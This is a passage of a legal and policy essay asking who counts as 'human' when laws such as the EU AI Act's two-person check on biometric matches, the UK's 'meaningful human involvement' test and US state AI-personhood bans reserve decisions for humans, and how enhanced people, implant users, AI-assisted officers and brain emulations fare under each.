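# Who counts as human when a decision is reserved for humans: enhanced, implanted, AI-assisted and emulated minds

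## Rules that require a human decision, and the minds they leave unclear

Some laws, treaties and policies reserve certain decisions, or the approval of them, for human beings. We will call such a provision a human-decision rule, and whoever or whatever makes the decision the decider. Drafters of these rules seldom say what a human is. They have had little reason to, because it was clear whether a decider was human. That is becoming less safe to assume. Some deciders now have electrodes in their brains, many reason with the help of AI, and software that copies a human brain is at least conceivable.

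The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 contains an unusually exact rule of this kind. Suppose police use software to compare faces in railway station footage with a list of wanted people, and it finds a match. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on that match until at least two natural persons have separately verified and confirmed it. "Natural person" is the legal term for a human individual, as opposed to a company or other legal entity. Both people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the rule requires two people because a wrong match can harm someone. The same passage allows both to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, so their checks may be less independent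 than "separately" suggests.

The rest of Article 14 is looser. It requires providers to build "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that natural persons can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, finds that Article 14(5) is the only provision in the Act that expressly requires a human *in the loop*, meaning that the process cannot finish without a person's conscious involvement. Elsewhere, a person might only monitor an automated process or decide whether to use the system at all. The commentary finds no sentence that plainly requires the organisations using these systems to apply oversight,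 though it argues that the duty follows from the Act's purpose.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are the fields where one would first expect face recognition at a distance. Nobody has to comply with the rule yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed Article 14. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product legislation. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So for some police software, the meaning of "natural persons" may not matter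 in practice until the end of the decade.

### Other rules of the same kind

International rules on the use of force are further behind. Diplomats in Geneva are discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention in those functions. A draft text that ThePrint quoted earlier in 2026 proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control" over them. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose review conference closed on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. Countries have not yet settled whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without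 Binding Agreement*.

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons, but the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would elaborate on it by requiring that human operators be able to supervise the system, intervene, and take manual control. The system would also have to give them monitoring data and keep records of how it selected its targets. As Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them, these requirements cover control of the machine and its lawful use, but not what counts as a human operator. Congress had not passed the bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

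In a political commitment in November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks, calls this a valuable first step. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must still turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Senate draft would go further, but only for the United States, by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

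Scharre and Depp describe the 2024 agreement as one that keeps humans in control. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, presents it as one that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. The two wordings have the same effect today, because the only alternative to an AI giving the order is a human giving it. An emulated general, running as software, might count as neither. In that case, a rule requiring human control would bar it from giving the order, but a rule that only excludes AI would not.

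### Four kinds of decider

An *enhanced person* is a biological human with cognition raised by drugs, genetic selection or editing, or other biological means. Such people exist if users of stimulants count, though nobody has shown that these methods can take a person far beyond the ordinary human range. A *brain–computer interface* (BCI) is a device that reads brain activity into a machine, stimulates the brain, or does both. People already use BCIs, and most of them are patients. An *AI-assisted decider* is a person who forms or expresses a judgment with the help of an AI system and without an implant, which is already common. An *emulation*, or upload, is software that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

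The two officers in the railway station example are already AI-assisted deciders, even if neither has ever used a chatbot. Their judgment starts from a candidate that software picked out, perhaps with a confidence score beside the face.

### Human, person, authority

To judge whether any of these deciders qualifies, we have to separate five ideas that people lump together in ordinary speech. Membership of the species *Homo sapiens* is a biological fact. Being a *natural person* is a legal status that human individuals have because they are human. A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, including natural persons, companies and, in a few countries, temples or rivers. A being has *moral status* if it has interests that others must respect for its own sake. *Authority* is the power to decide for other people or in their name, and it comes from an appointment,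 an election or a law.

A six-year-old child belongs to the human species, she is a natural person and therefore a legal one, and few people would rank her moral status below an adult's. Yet no police force may have her confirm a biometric match, and nobody thinks this wrongs her. A company is nearly the opposite case. It belongs to no species and is not a natural person, and most people would deny that it has interests that matter for its own sake, but it can hold considerable authority. Some countries let one company sit on the board of another. Most countries require directors to be natural persons, which is itself a human-decision rule, though its drafters were presumably thinking about companies, not software.

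Article 14(5) combines two of these ideas. The child is a natural person but lacks the competence, training and authority, while a firm that specialises in comparing faces might be very competent but would fail because it is not a natural person. An emulation of an experienced officer would, on the face of it, have the officer's competence and training, and the police force could try to give it authority. Whether it qualified would then depend on whether the words "natural persons" cover it.

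Moral status alone doesn't settle who should make these decisions. If an emulation can suffer, people may owe it a great deal, including protection from deletion, without owing it the power to sign off on a match, just as they don't owe that power to the child. Someone can therefore exclude emulations from a human-decision rule without claiming that emulations don't matter.

### How wide to draw the line

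A drafter could define "human" narrowly, so that only a member of the species with an unmodified biological brain may decide. This definition is fairly easy to apply, but it limits important decisions to present human abilities, however much better some other decider becomes. In Principle already treats it as doubtful that people can properly oversee a machine that exceeds their own intellectual abilities, and the ChinaTalk conversation discusses what should happen when AI outperforms humans in fields where governments have insisted on a human in the loop. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object to the "human exceptionalism" they see in EU technology law. They argue that trusting people simply because they are people may entrench flawed practices and hide the improvements that well-designed automation could bring.

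Taken alone, these arguments favour more automation at least as much as they favour a wider definition of "human". A wider definition would keep the rule but let enhanced people, and perhaps emulations, make the decision faster or with better information. Its appeal depends on these decision-makers still being like us in whatever respect made the rule worth having.

The drawbacks of a narrow definition last longer when lawmakers can't easily change it. The EU amended its AI Act about two years after adopting it. But the weapons convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a change, and a narrow definition in a protocol to the convention could easily stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply.

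A wide definition, by contrast, could leave the rule in force without reserving anything for humans. If the drafter includes anything that reasons as a human does, an emulation of a serving officer seems to qualify. So, perhaps, does the same emulation after its owner has edited out its fatigue, and later its doubts. A language model trained on ten years of the officer's verdicts might qualify too, if its verdicts nearly always match hers. None of these steps is very large, but together they could let a police force satisfy the two-person rule with two programs.

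A narrow definition and a loose one would also do harm at different times. No emulated minds exist yet, so a narrow definition excludes almost nobody today, provided it still covers people who have implants or take prescribed drugs. A loose definition could do harm as soon as it took effect, because programs that imitate human judgment are already on sale. This is a decent reason to begin with a narrow definition, but it is little help in deciding how long to keep it.

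### Whether the decider is human, and whether the human decided

Some of the worry about wide definitions of "human" is about a separate question, whether a human made the decision. A rule can fail because the decider isn't human, or because a human was present but didn't make the decision. Two officers who click "confirm" after a one-second glance are human, but it is doubtful that they decided anything.

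Autonomous weapons are a starker case. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes a weapon that, once a human activates it, selects a target and attacks without further approval. The operator decides only to activate the weapon, and may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

Schwemer and Koivisto find the same weakness across EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions with legal or similar effects. The right has many exceptions, and where national law permits such decisions, the safeguards must include human intervention. They doubt that anyone has established what this intervention contributes. It might bring accountability, or the person might be there largely for show. They add that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman capacities in its overseers,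 who must monitor, interpret and intervene in systems they may not fully understand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes checks ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can establish that the two officers were at their desks with the right certificates, but finding out whether they would have caught a wrong match takes something closer to an experiment.

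A human who gets help from a machine may still have made the decision. In Principle reads the Act as allowing overseers to use other machines for support, so long as the machines do not replace their own awareness of what the system is doing. That is a sensible limit, although awareness is hard to observe from outside.

The four kinds of decider raise these questions to different degrees. An AI-assisted officer is clearly human, but the verdict may have been the software's rather than hers. An emulation might study the two faces for an hour and reach its own conclusion, but it would still be unclear whether the rule allows it to decide. An enhanced person raises little difficulty on either question, at least while the enhancement is modest. A person with an implant is harder to place, because software may decode her brain activity into the recorded answer, and a device that stimulates her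 brain may have helped produce that answer. The two questions need different solutions, since a stricter definition of "human" would not prevent a hurried click, and careful procedure would not make an emulation a natural person.

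## Reading what existing laws mean by a human

Most laws that require a human decision define the machine, or describe how much a person must do, and leave the reader to work out what a human is. Some still exclude certain deciders quite firmly, though their drafters probably never considered those deciders.

### The AI Act

Article 14(5) requires two natural persons, but the AI Act does not define the term, so national law has to supply much of its meaning. Under the German Civil Code, for example, a human being's legal capacity begins at the completion of birth. An officer who takes stimulants or has electrodes in her brain passes that test, because it depends only on birth. An emulation has never been born, though its supporters might argue that it is the officer it copies, continuing in another form, and that she was born. But a second copy would then also be her, so the two copies could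 hardly be the two people Article 14(5) requires.

The Act does define an AI system. Article 3(1) describes it as "a machine-based system" designed to work with some autonomy, which "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. An emulation seems to fit, because it runs on a machine, receives two pictures of faces and works out an answer. Copying its way of reasoning from a brain probably doesn't exempt it, because writing software to reproduce a brain is still designing software. If the emulation is an AI system, then under Article 14 natural persons would have to be able to override and stop it in a high-risk use, and it could not be one of the overseers.

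Software inside an implant probably fits the definition of an AI system as well. A decoder that uses machine learning to turn brain signals into words infers an output from an input. The woman who wears it is still a natural person, even though part of her equipment is an AI system. The definition does not settle how to classify a decision that she and the decoder produce together.

### Decisions that are "solely" automated

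Other laws refer to humans indirectly, by describing a process without one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right against automated decisions, but it covers only a decision "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, "solely" would let a company escape the article by having a clerk approve each result without considering it, though the EU's Court of Justice has since given the article a wider reach in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

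The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is based solely on automated processing under the Act if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations listing cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

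This wording improves on "solely", but only for the question of whether a human made the decision. "Meaningful" describes the involvement, and the Act doesn't define "human". Suppose an emulation of a loan officer spends an hour on an application and turns it down for good reasons. If the emulation counts as human, its involvement was meaningful; otherwise no human was involved, however carefully the emulation thought. A court today would probably find that no human was involved, because a computer carried out every step.

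California enacted a law in September 2026 against firing decisions that AI makes alone. If a ban like this is read as a limit on machines, its scope depends on what counts as AI. It would stop an emulated personnel manager from dismissing anyone by itself only if the emulation counts as AI.

### "Individual" and the species

Under section 8 of Title 1 of the US Code, which dates from 2002, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal statutes and regulations must include "every infant member of the species homo sapiens who is born alive". Congress was making sure that newborns counted at any stage of development, and the word "include" means that the section doesn't rule out anything else. The section also doesn't cover the adjective "human" on its own, which is the word used in the Pentagon's requirement of "human judgment" over autonomous weapons.

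In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that when the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", it means a human being. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied for patents naming his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The court relied on *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), in which the Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute as excluding organisations. The Federal Circuit also noted that the Patent Act refers to the inventor as "himself or herself".

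*Thaler* is good authority that AI software is not an individual. It is weaker authority about emulations, because the court took the meaning of "human being" for granted, since nobody claimed the program was human. The Supreme Court had been distinguishing people from organisations, which is a different boundary. The Federal Circuit also expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help, so the case offers little guidance on people who make decisions with AI's help.

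### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have gone further and legislated that AI is not a person, beginning with Idaho in 2022. Idaho's law, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Companies, municipalities and other entities that were already legal persons keep their status. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the bill's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Those examples do not include people with implants or uploaded minds.

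The Utah Legislature followed with a longer law, *Legal Personhood* (2024), which forbids courts, the legislature and other state bodies with adjudicatory or rulemaking power from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven categories of thing, including AI, inanimate objects, weather and plants. The last category is "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", and the law defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed in state court, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional on its face. The case was still pending in June 2026.

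North Dakota's 2023 law is milder than the others it is often listed with. The original bill would have prohibited personhood for AI, animals and even corporations, but Liebman explains that legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person". That definition, in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, includes individuals, organisations and government bodies, and excludes AI, "an animal" and inanimate objects. Taken literally, excluding animals would exclude human beings too. Nobody will read it that way, since *Section 1-01-49 other general definitions* in the state's code separately defines an "individual" as a human being. Still, the wording shows how much these drafters relied on everyone knowing what a human is.

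Tennessee's law of April 2026 has the widest wording. It excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person", according to the summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The introduced bill, which is on the legislative database LegiPlex, was wider still and defined both "human being" and "natural person" as an individual living member of the species. LegiList's *SB 837* records that the Senate replaced that text on 6 April with the single sentence about "person". The law firm Orrick still lists the law as excluding AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person" as well, so summaries need checking against the enacted text.

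More states have proposed bills, though not all are advancing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and its eleven categories. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood bill by 94 votes to 2, but it apparently went no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. Ohio's bill was in a committee chaired by the bill's sponsor, who thought none of the committee's AI bills were ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*.

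### Whether these laws catch an emulation or an implant

The Idaho, Utah and North Dakota provisions do not define artificial intelligence. If the term means a machine doing what would take intelligence in a person, an emulation is AI. One could argue that only the medium is artificial, and that the intelligence is an ordinary human one that engineers have moved. A Utah court would probably reject this, because the bill's sponsor told a Senate committee that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it" (quoted in Liebman). If the argument succeeded, the state could not easily use the species definition to deny the emulation personhood. That definition applies through the category for members of a taxonomic domain, one of the broadest groups of living things, and software belongs to none of them. The state would have to call the emulation an inanimate object.

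The argument would fail in Tennessee, because an emulation is a software program whether or not its intelligence is artificial. Tennessee's wording is therefore more reliable for a drafter who wants to exclude emulations, but more troublesome for one who might later want to admit some.

None of the four laws should affect a person with an implant. They deny status to the device, and having one implanted doesn't turn a patient into a machine. Utah's species definition makes this especially clear, since electrodes don't change a person's species. Tennessee dropped its species definition, but its exclusion covers hardware and software as such, and only a very strained reading would extend it to a patient with an implant.

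A more basic limit of these laws is that they may not keep a decision with a human. Utah defines legal personhood as a set of legal rights and obligations. A police force there that let software confirm face matches would be delegating a task without necessarily recognising any right in the software, so the law might not apply. In North Dakota and Tennessee, the definition of "person" feeds into other statutes, and a rule requiring "a person" to approve something would exclude software. But North Dakota's definition also includes organisations, so a company could give the approval, and it might use software to decide. Liebman cites legal scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of corporations that AI operates. A drafter who wants a human decision should therefore write "individual" or "natural person", although Tennessee's enacted sentence defines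 neither term.

Legislators do seem to worry about who makes decisions. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI systems that companies have appointed as chief executives and that candidates have tried to get elected. Ohio's bill comes closer to regulating this directly, because it would bar AI from being an officer, employer, employee or spouse. Its sponsor told reporters he wanted to stop AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions, according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026). Listing the offices closed to AI serves that aim more directly than a declaration about personhood.

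The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws and bills it surveyed distinguishes present AI from whatever comes next, and that none has a sunset clause, which would make it lapse unless legislators renewed it. The first omission matters most for emulations, because someone who voted to stop a chatbot from owning property may have had no view about a copy of a human brain.

### The "reasonable creature" in English law

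Lawrence and Brazier (2018), in *Legally Human?*, ask how English law would treat "novel beings", meaning conscious creatures that reason at least as well as humans. They consider three: the "posthuman", a radically enhanced human or the descendant of one; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to be a conscious machine; and an organism built from synthetic DNA. They find no definition of "human" in English common law or in the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life of "everyone". In a Council of Europe guide, "everyone" means only humans, but the European Court of Human Rights would be free to disagree.

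The common-law test comes from Sir Edward Coke, a seventeenth-century judge who defined murder as the unlawful killing of "any reasonable creature in rerum natura" (in being). Lawyers have traditionally taken "reasonable" to mean "human". But the legal scholar Louis Waller, whom Lawrence and Brazier follow here, thought Coke was using it in an older sense, of having the faculty of reason. The difference hardly mattered while humans were the only creatures known to reason at that level, but an AGI would satisfy the older sense and fail the traditional one.

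Lawrence and Brazier imagine two distant cousins with similar abilities. Zara got hers through ordinary inheritance and education, while Ava, a posthuman, got hers through biotechnology. Lawrence and Brazier think it would be nonsense to call Zara human and Ava not. Both women descend from humans and carry human DNA, and nobody seriously doubts that children born after mitochondrial replacement are human, even though the procedure changes their genetic inheritance. The argument also covers today's enhanced people, who differ far less from everyone else than a posthuman would.

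Two old exceptions might still cause trouble. The first is for "monsters", whom some writers thought the law did not protect even if a woman had given birth to them. In 2000 the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins when the operation would kill the weaker one, Mary. Her brain, heart and lungs barely functioned, yet the judges refused to call her a monster, and Lord Justice Brooke held that the law of murder protected her. He left open whether a more extreme case might fall outside that protection.

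The other exception concerns creatures that have not been "born alive". An English court in 1990 took this to require breathing through one's own lungs, independently of the mother, which no software could do. Lawrence and Brazier draw a looser test from the case, that the creature must be able to exist without depending on one specific party. An emulation might pass this test if it could run on anybody's computers, but might fail if it worked only on its maker's servers.

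Lawrence and Brazier then ask whether the ability to reason should be enough even for something that isn't human. In 2014 a New York court refused to free a chimpanzee named Tommy, on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for what they do. Lawrence and Brazier observe that this objection would not apply to their novel beings, who could do both. They conclude that the case for giving all three kinds the rights to life, liberty and freedom from inhumane treatment is strong, though they do not claim it is unanswerable.

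Their three kinds do not include emulations. Like the AGI, an emulation has no human body or DNA. Like the posthuman, it has a human origin, though it comes from copying. If the faculty of reason is what counts, an emulation has as strong a claim as either.

### Why a right to life does not decide who may decide

The law sets a low bar for whom we may not kill, which suits that purpose but makes the test useless for choosing officers to check a match. In the case of the twins, the law of murder rightly protected Mary even though she had almost no brain function, but no one would infer that she could have made a decision on another person's behalf. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Utah's code gives unborn persons the same right to life as born ones, and they obviously hold no offices.

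Lawmakers can also grant rights separately. Liebman describes a "bundle theory", on which legal personhood is a cluster of distinct elements, such as holding fundamental rights or being liable for harm. Lawrence and Brazier stop at basic protections. They leave open the question of the right to vote, and ask how reproductive rights could apply to an AGI able to copy itself without limit. Copying raises at least as difficult a problem for authority, because an emulation with one vote could gain more votes by copying itself.

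History supports the separation but reflects badly on those who relied on it. Naffine (2003), in *Who are Law's Persons?*, recalls that well into the twentieth century courts kept women out of certain public offices by holding that they were not "persons" for that purpose. The law treated women as persons in most other respects, and offences against the person protected them, except from rape by a husband. In 1929 the Privy Council, then the highest court for Canada, accepted that women were persons who could sit in the Canadian Senate.

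So the law can use the word "person" both to protect a being and to deny it authority, but that doesn't settle whether it should. The women's cases are a warning against treating the word as a justification. Someone who excludes an emulation because it is not a "natural person" may be right about the text, but still needs a reason for the text to exclude it. That reason would have to be better than the ones those courts had, such as doubt about whether the emulation is a faithful copy or about who controls it.

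### A legislature that had to classify mixtures

Parliament has already had to legislate for embryos that are partly human. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". Lawrence and Brazier complain that this doesn't help anyone decide whether an embryo is human. By 2008 scientists wanted to put human nuclei into animal eggs for research, and Parliament amended the Act to create a new category, the *human admixed embryo*.

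The amendment lists ways of making embryos that combine human and animal material, including replacing the nucleus of an animal egg with a human one, fertilising an egg of one species with sperm of the other, and adding animal DNA or cells to a human embryo. A final clause covers any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA, provided the animal DNA "is not predominant". Researchers may create and keep these embryos under licence for no more than 14 days, and nobody may place one in a woman. Ministers can amend the list by regulation as science develops, but not repeal it.

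Parliament gave these embryos their own status and rules instead of declaring them human or not human. A drafter could do the same for emulations or for people whose implants contribute to their decisions. The catch-all clause would be harder to adapt, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a verdict came from an implant, whereas a laboratory can measure how much of an embryo's DNA came from an animal. The embryo rules are also about what people may do to the embryos, so even a successful category modelled on them would leave open what its members may decide.

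### Four deciders under three texts

The table applies three of these texts to the four kinds of decision-maker. Answers marked "stated" follow directly from the wording, while those marked "inferred" depend on an argument, usually because the text leaves a word undefined.

| Decider | EU AI Act: two "natural persons" must confirm a match | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: "meaningful human involvement" | Tennessee's 2026 law: "person" excludes software and machines |
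|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced person | Inferred: qualifies, given the required competence, training and authority | Inferred: human, so only the quality of her involvement matters | Inferred: still a person |
| Person with a BCI | Inferred: she qualifies, and her decoder is probably an AI system | Inferred: depends on how far her own thinking settled the answer | Stated: the device is not a person. Inferred: she is |
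| AI-assisted decider | Stated: may check a match that software proposed, given the required competence, training and authority | Stated: her involvement must be meaningful, and the extent of profiling is relevant | Stated: the software is not a person. Inferred: she is |
| Emulation | Inferred: not a natural person, and probably an AI system itself | Inferred: probably not human, so its involvement does not count | Stated: not a person, since it is a software program |

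## Matching the definition to the purpose of the rule

Where a law leaves "human" undefined, whoever applies it has to choose a meaning, and it is sensible to start from why lawmakers reserved the decision for humans. A rule meant to catch a machine's mistakes requires a decider who is good at catching them, while a rule meant to keep citizens governing themselves requires a citizen, and the same being might not meet both requirements. We will use *eligibility test* to mean a rule's criterion for who may make the decision.

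Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, find that even policymakers who deliberately put a human into an automated process rarely say what that person is there to do. They list nine possible roles. The human may correct the system's errors, act as a backstop when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. The human may also slow the process, connect the system to its users, or keep a job that software would otherwise take. The ninth role is that of a "stand-in", who is there to show that someone has acted on the risk, and they suspect that many humans in the loop serve this purpose. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare such uses of the phrase "human in the loop" to corporate greenwashing. A rule that only requires a stand-in does not need a careful definition of "human", because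 any employee can fill the role.

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein reads the empirical studies as consistently failing to support the usual reasons for human oversight, which are better performance, human agency and clear responsibility. He thinks it more useful to ask what position the human occupies, because the law may require a final decision-maker, a system operator or merely an input to a supply chain, and each has a different relationship with the organisation that controls the automation. On this view, the "human" in a rule is usually an employee, and a definition that ignores the employer leaves out much of what determines the employee's decision.

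A rule's purpose can often be inferred from its wording. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that Article 14 of the AI Act gives the aim of oversight as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and doesn't mention human autonomy. The rule on biometric matches requires two people to check a match, and a second person does little for the suspect's dignity but may well catch a mistake. The rule also doesn't apply where national law finds it disproportionate, which would be odd if a machine's verdict were in itself an affront to dignity. So its main purpose is probably to prevent errors, including biased ones. Crootof and colleagues note that face recognition has been less accurate for Black women than for white men, and think this may have led EU lawmakers to want a human check.

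### Catching errors

Michigan's unemployment agency once used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't monitor, and when they failed to reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong. The comparison is rough, because nobody assigned cases to reviewers at random, and 44 percent is still a terrible error rate. But the difference is some evidence that the reviewers caught errors the software missed.

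If the rule is meant to catch a machine's mistakes, the decider must be able to notice them and have the power to act on them. Being human helps only because humans tend to make different mistakes from machines. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that a blood transfusion is available, while the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.

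The same point explains what a second officer contributes. Suppose each officer would accept one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same false match only one time in a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both defer to the confidence score on the screen, the rate stays at one in ten and the second officer adds nothing. Two copies of one program would make almost the same mistakes, so the second copy would add very little.

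*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risks, decide and intervene. A good test would cover every step, since someone could fail at any of them. An examiner could slip known false matches into the queue, count how many each officer stops, and see how often both officers miss the same ones. The examiner should also count the correct matches each officer rejects, since an officer who rejects everything will stop every false match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a condition called tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human's reasons. The examiner could check this by giving an officer a good reason to doubt a match, such as an alibi, and seeing whether the outcome changes.

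People may lose this ability even if no one replaces them. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that human review works for narrow tools because the officer judges whether an output makes sense in a context she knows. General-purpose AI does the analysis itself, so checking it properly would take her the time the software was supposed to save.

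Catching errors does not in itself require a human. If a program caught more false matches than officers do, and made different mistakes from the matching software, a rule meant only to catch errors should let the program do the checking. Readers who dislike that conclusion probably think the rule has another purpose as well.

### Answering for the decision

A decision may be reserved for a human so that somebody is responsible for it. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to blame her if she had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, she is what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", blamed for something she could not control. On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, helmsmen unknowingly transferred steering control between stations and could not spot the small notice showing which station had it, and the ship collided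 with another vessel. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns against scapegoating the human, because human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside her control.

The decider also has to be someone whom liability can affect. Corrêa and colleagues explain that the law justifies liability partly because wrongdoers can compensate their victims, and partly because the prospect of consequences can deter people from doing wrong. They call these abilities "inherently human, so far", which seems too strong, since companies pay damages and change their conduct to avoid fines. But companies can't go to prison or feel ashamed. Whether a rule needs a human for accountability therefore depends on which sanctions its drafter has in mind.

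Anyone testing for this property should ask whether the decider could have refused and what she would lose by deciding badly. What an emulation would lose depends partly on whether it owns anything and whether its operator could restore it from a backup made before it was punished.

### Respect for the person affected

Many Europeans consider it an affront to dignity for a machine alone to make an important decision about someone. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave, whose work Crootof and colleagues summarise, traces EU limits on automated decisions to a worry that a system will objectify a person by reducing them to their "data shadow". The dignity argument has a strong version, in which a human decider shows respect simply by being human, and a weak version, in which the decider shows respect through actions such as listening to the person's circumstances or letting them contest the result.

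The weak version is easier to defend. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher whose student keeps failing. The teacher talks to him rather than assuming he is lazy, learns that he has a learning disability or is looking after his siblings, and extends his deadlines. The student needed someone who would ask, understand the answer and be free to act on it. An inspector can test for that by checking whether people get a chance to explain themselves and whether their explanations ever change results. An emulated teacher might do better on this test than a human teacher with four hundred students.

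The strong version is about what the decider is, so nobody can test it by looking at performance. Of all the reasons, it comes closest to demanding a human as such, but it doesn't help the drafter define one. Another legal scholar, Tal Zarsky, dismisses it as "neo-Luddite", which is a little quick, since people do seem to care who judges them. A 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, though the source of the data mattered far more. But surveys like this measure how legitimate a process seems, and a human with no influence over the result could make it seem more so.

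### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy those who judge should be liable to be judged in turn, which they call *role-reversibility*. A juror who knows that she could one day be on trial looks at the defendant and thinks that, but for luck, it might have been her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it is why juries arose.

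*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), a sequel to the first article, describes the argument as a "deontic" reason, one that doesn't depend on results, so it would hold even if a machine gave better verdicts by every practical measure. But the first article suggests that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges once it has robot defendants. The sequel seems less open to this, since it argues that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. The two positions are consistent only if a robot that can stand trial is no longer mere automation, which is roughly what anyone arguing for an emulated judge would need to show.

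Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If its purpose is to stop judges from being harsher than they would want others to be towards them, human judges could need it while a machine with no inclination to harshness would not. The dispute is over whether reciprocity is valuable in itself or only as a precaution, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle it.

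The decider must be exposed to the same kind of decision, with the same consequences. The test is whether it could be the subject of such a case and whether the penalty would be a penalty for it. The two officers who check a biometric match pass, because they also walk through railway stations and the software could mistake either of them for a wanted person. An emulation does not pass, because it has no face for the cameras to scan.

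### Self-government and the spread of power

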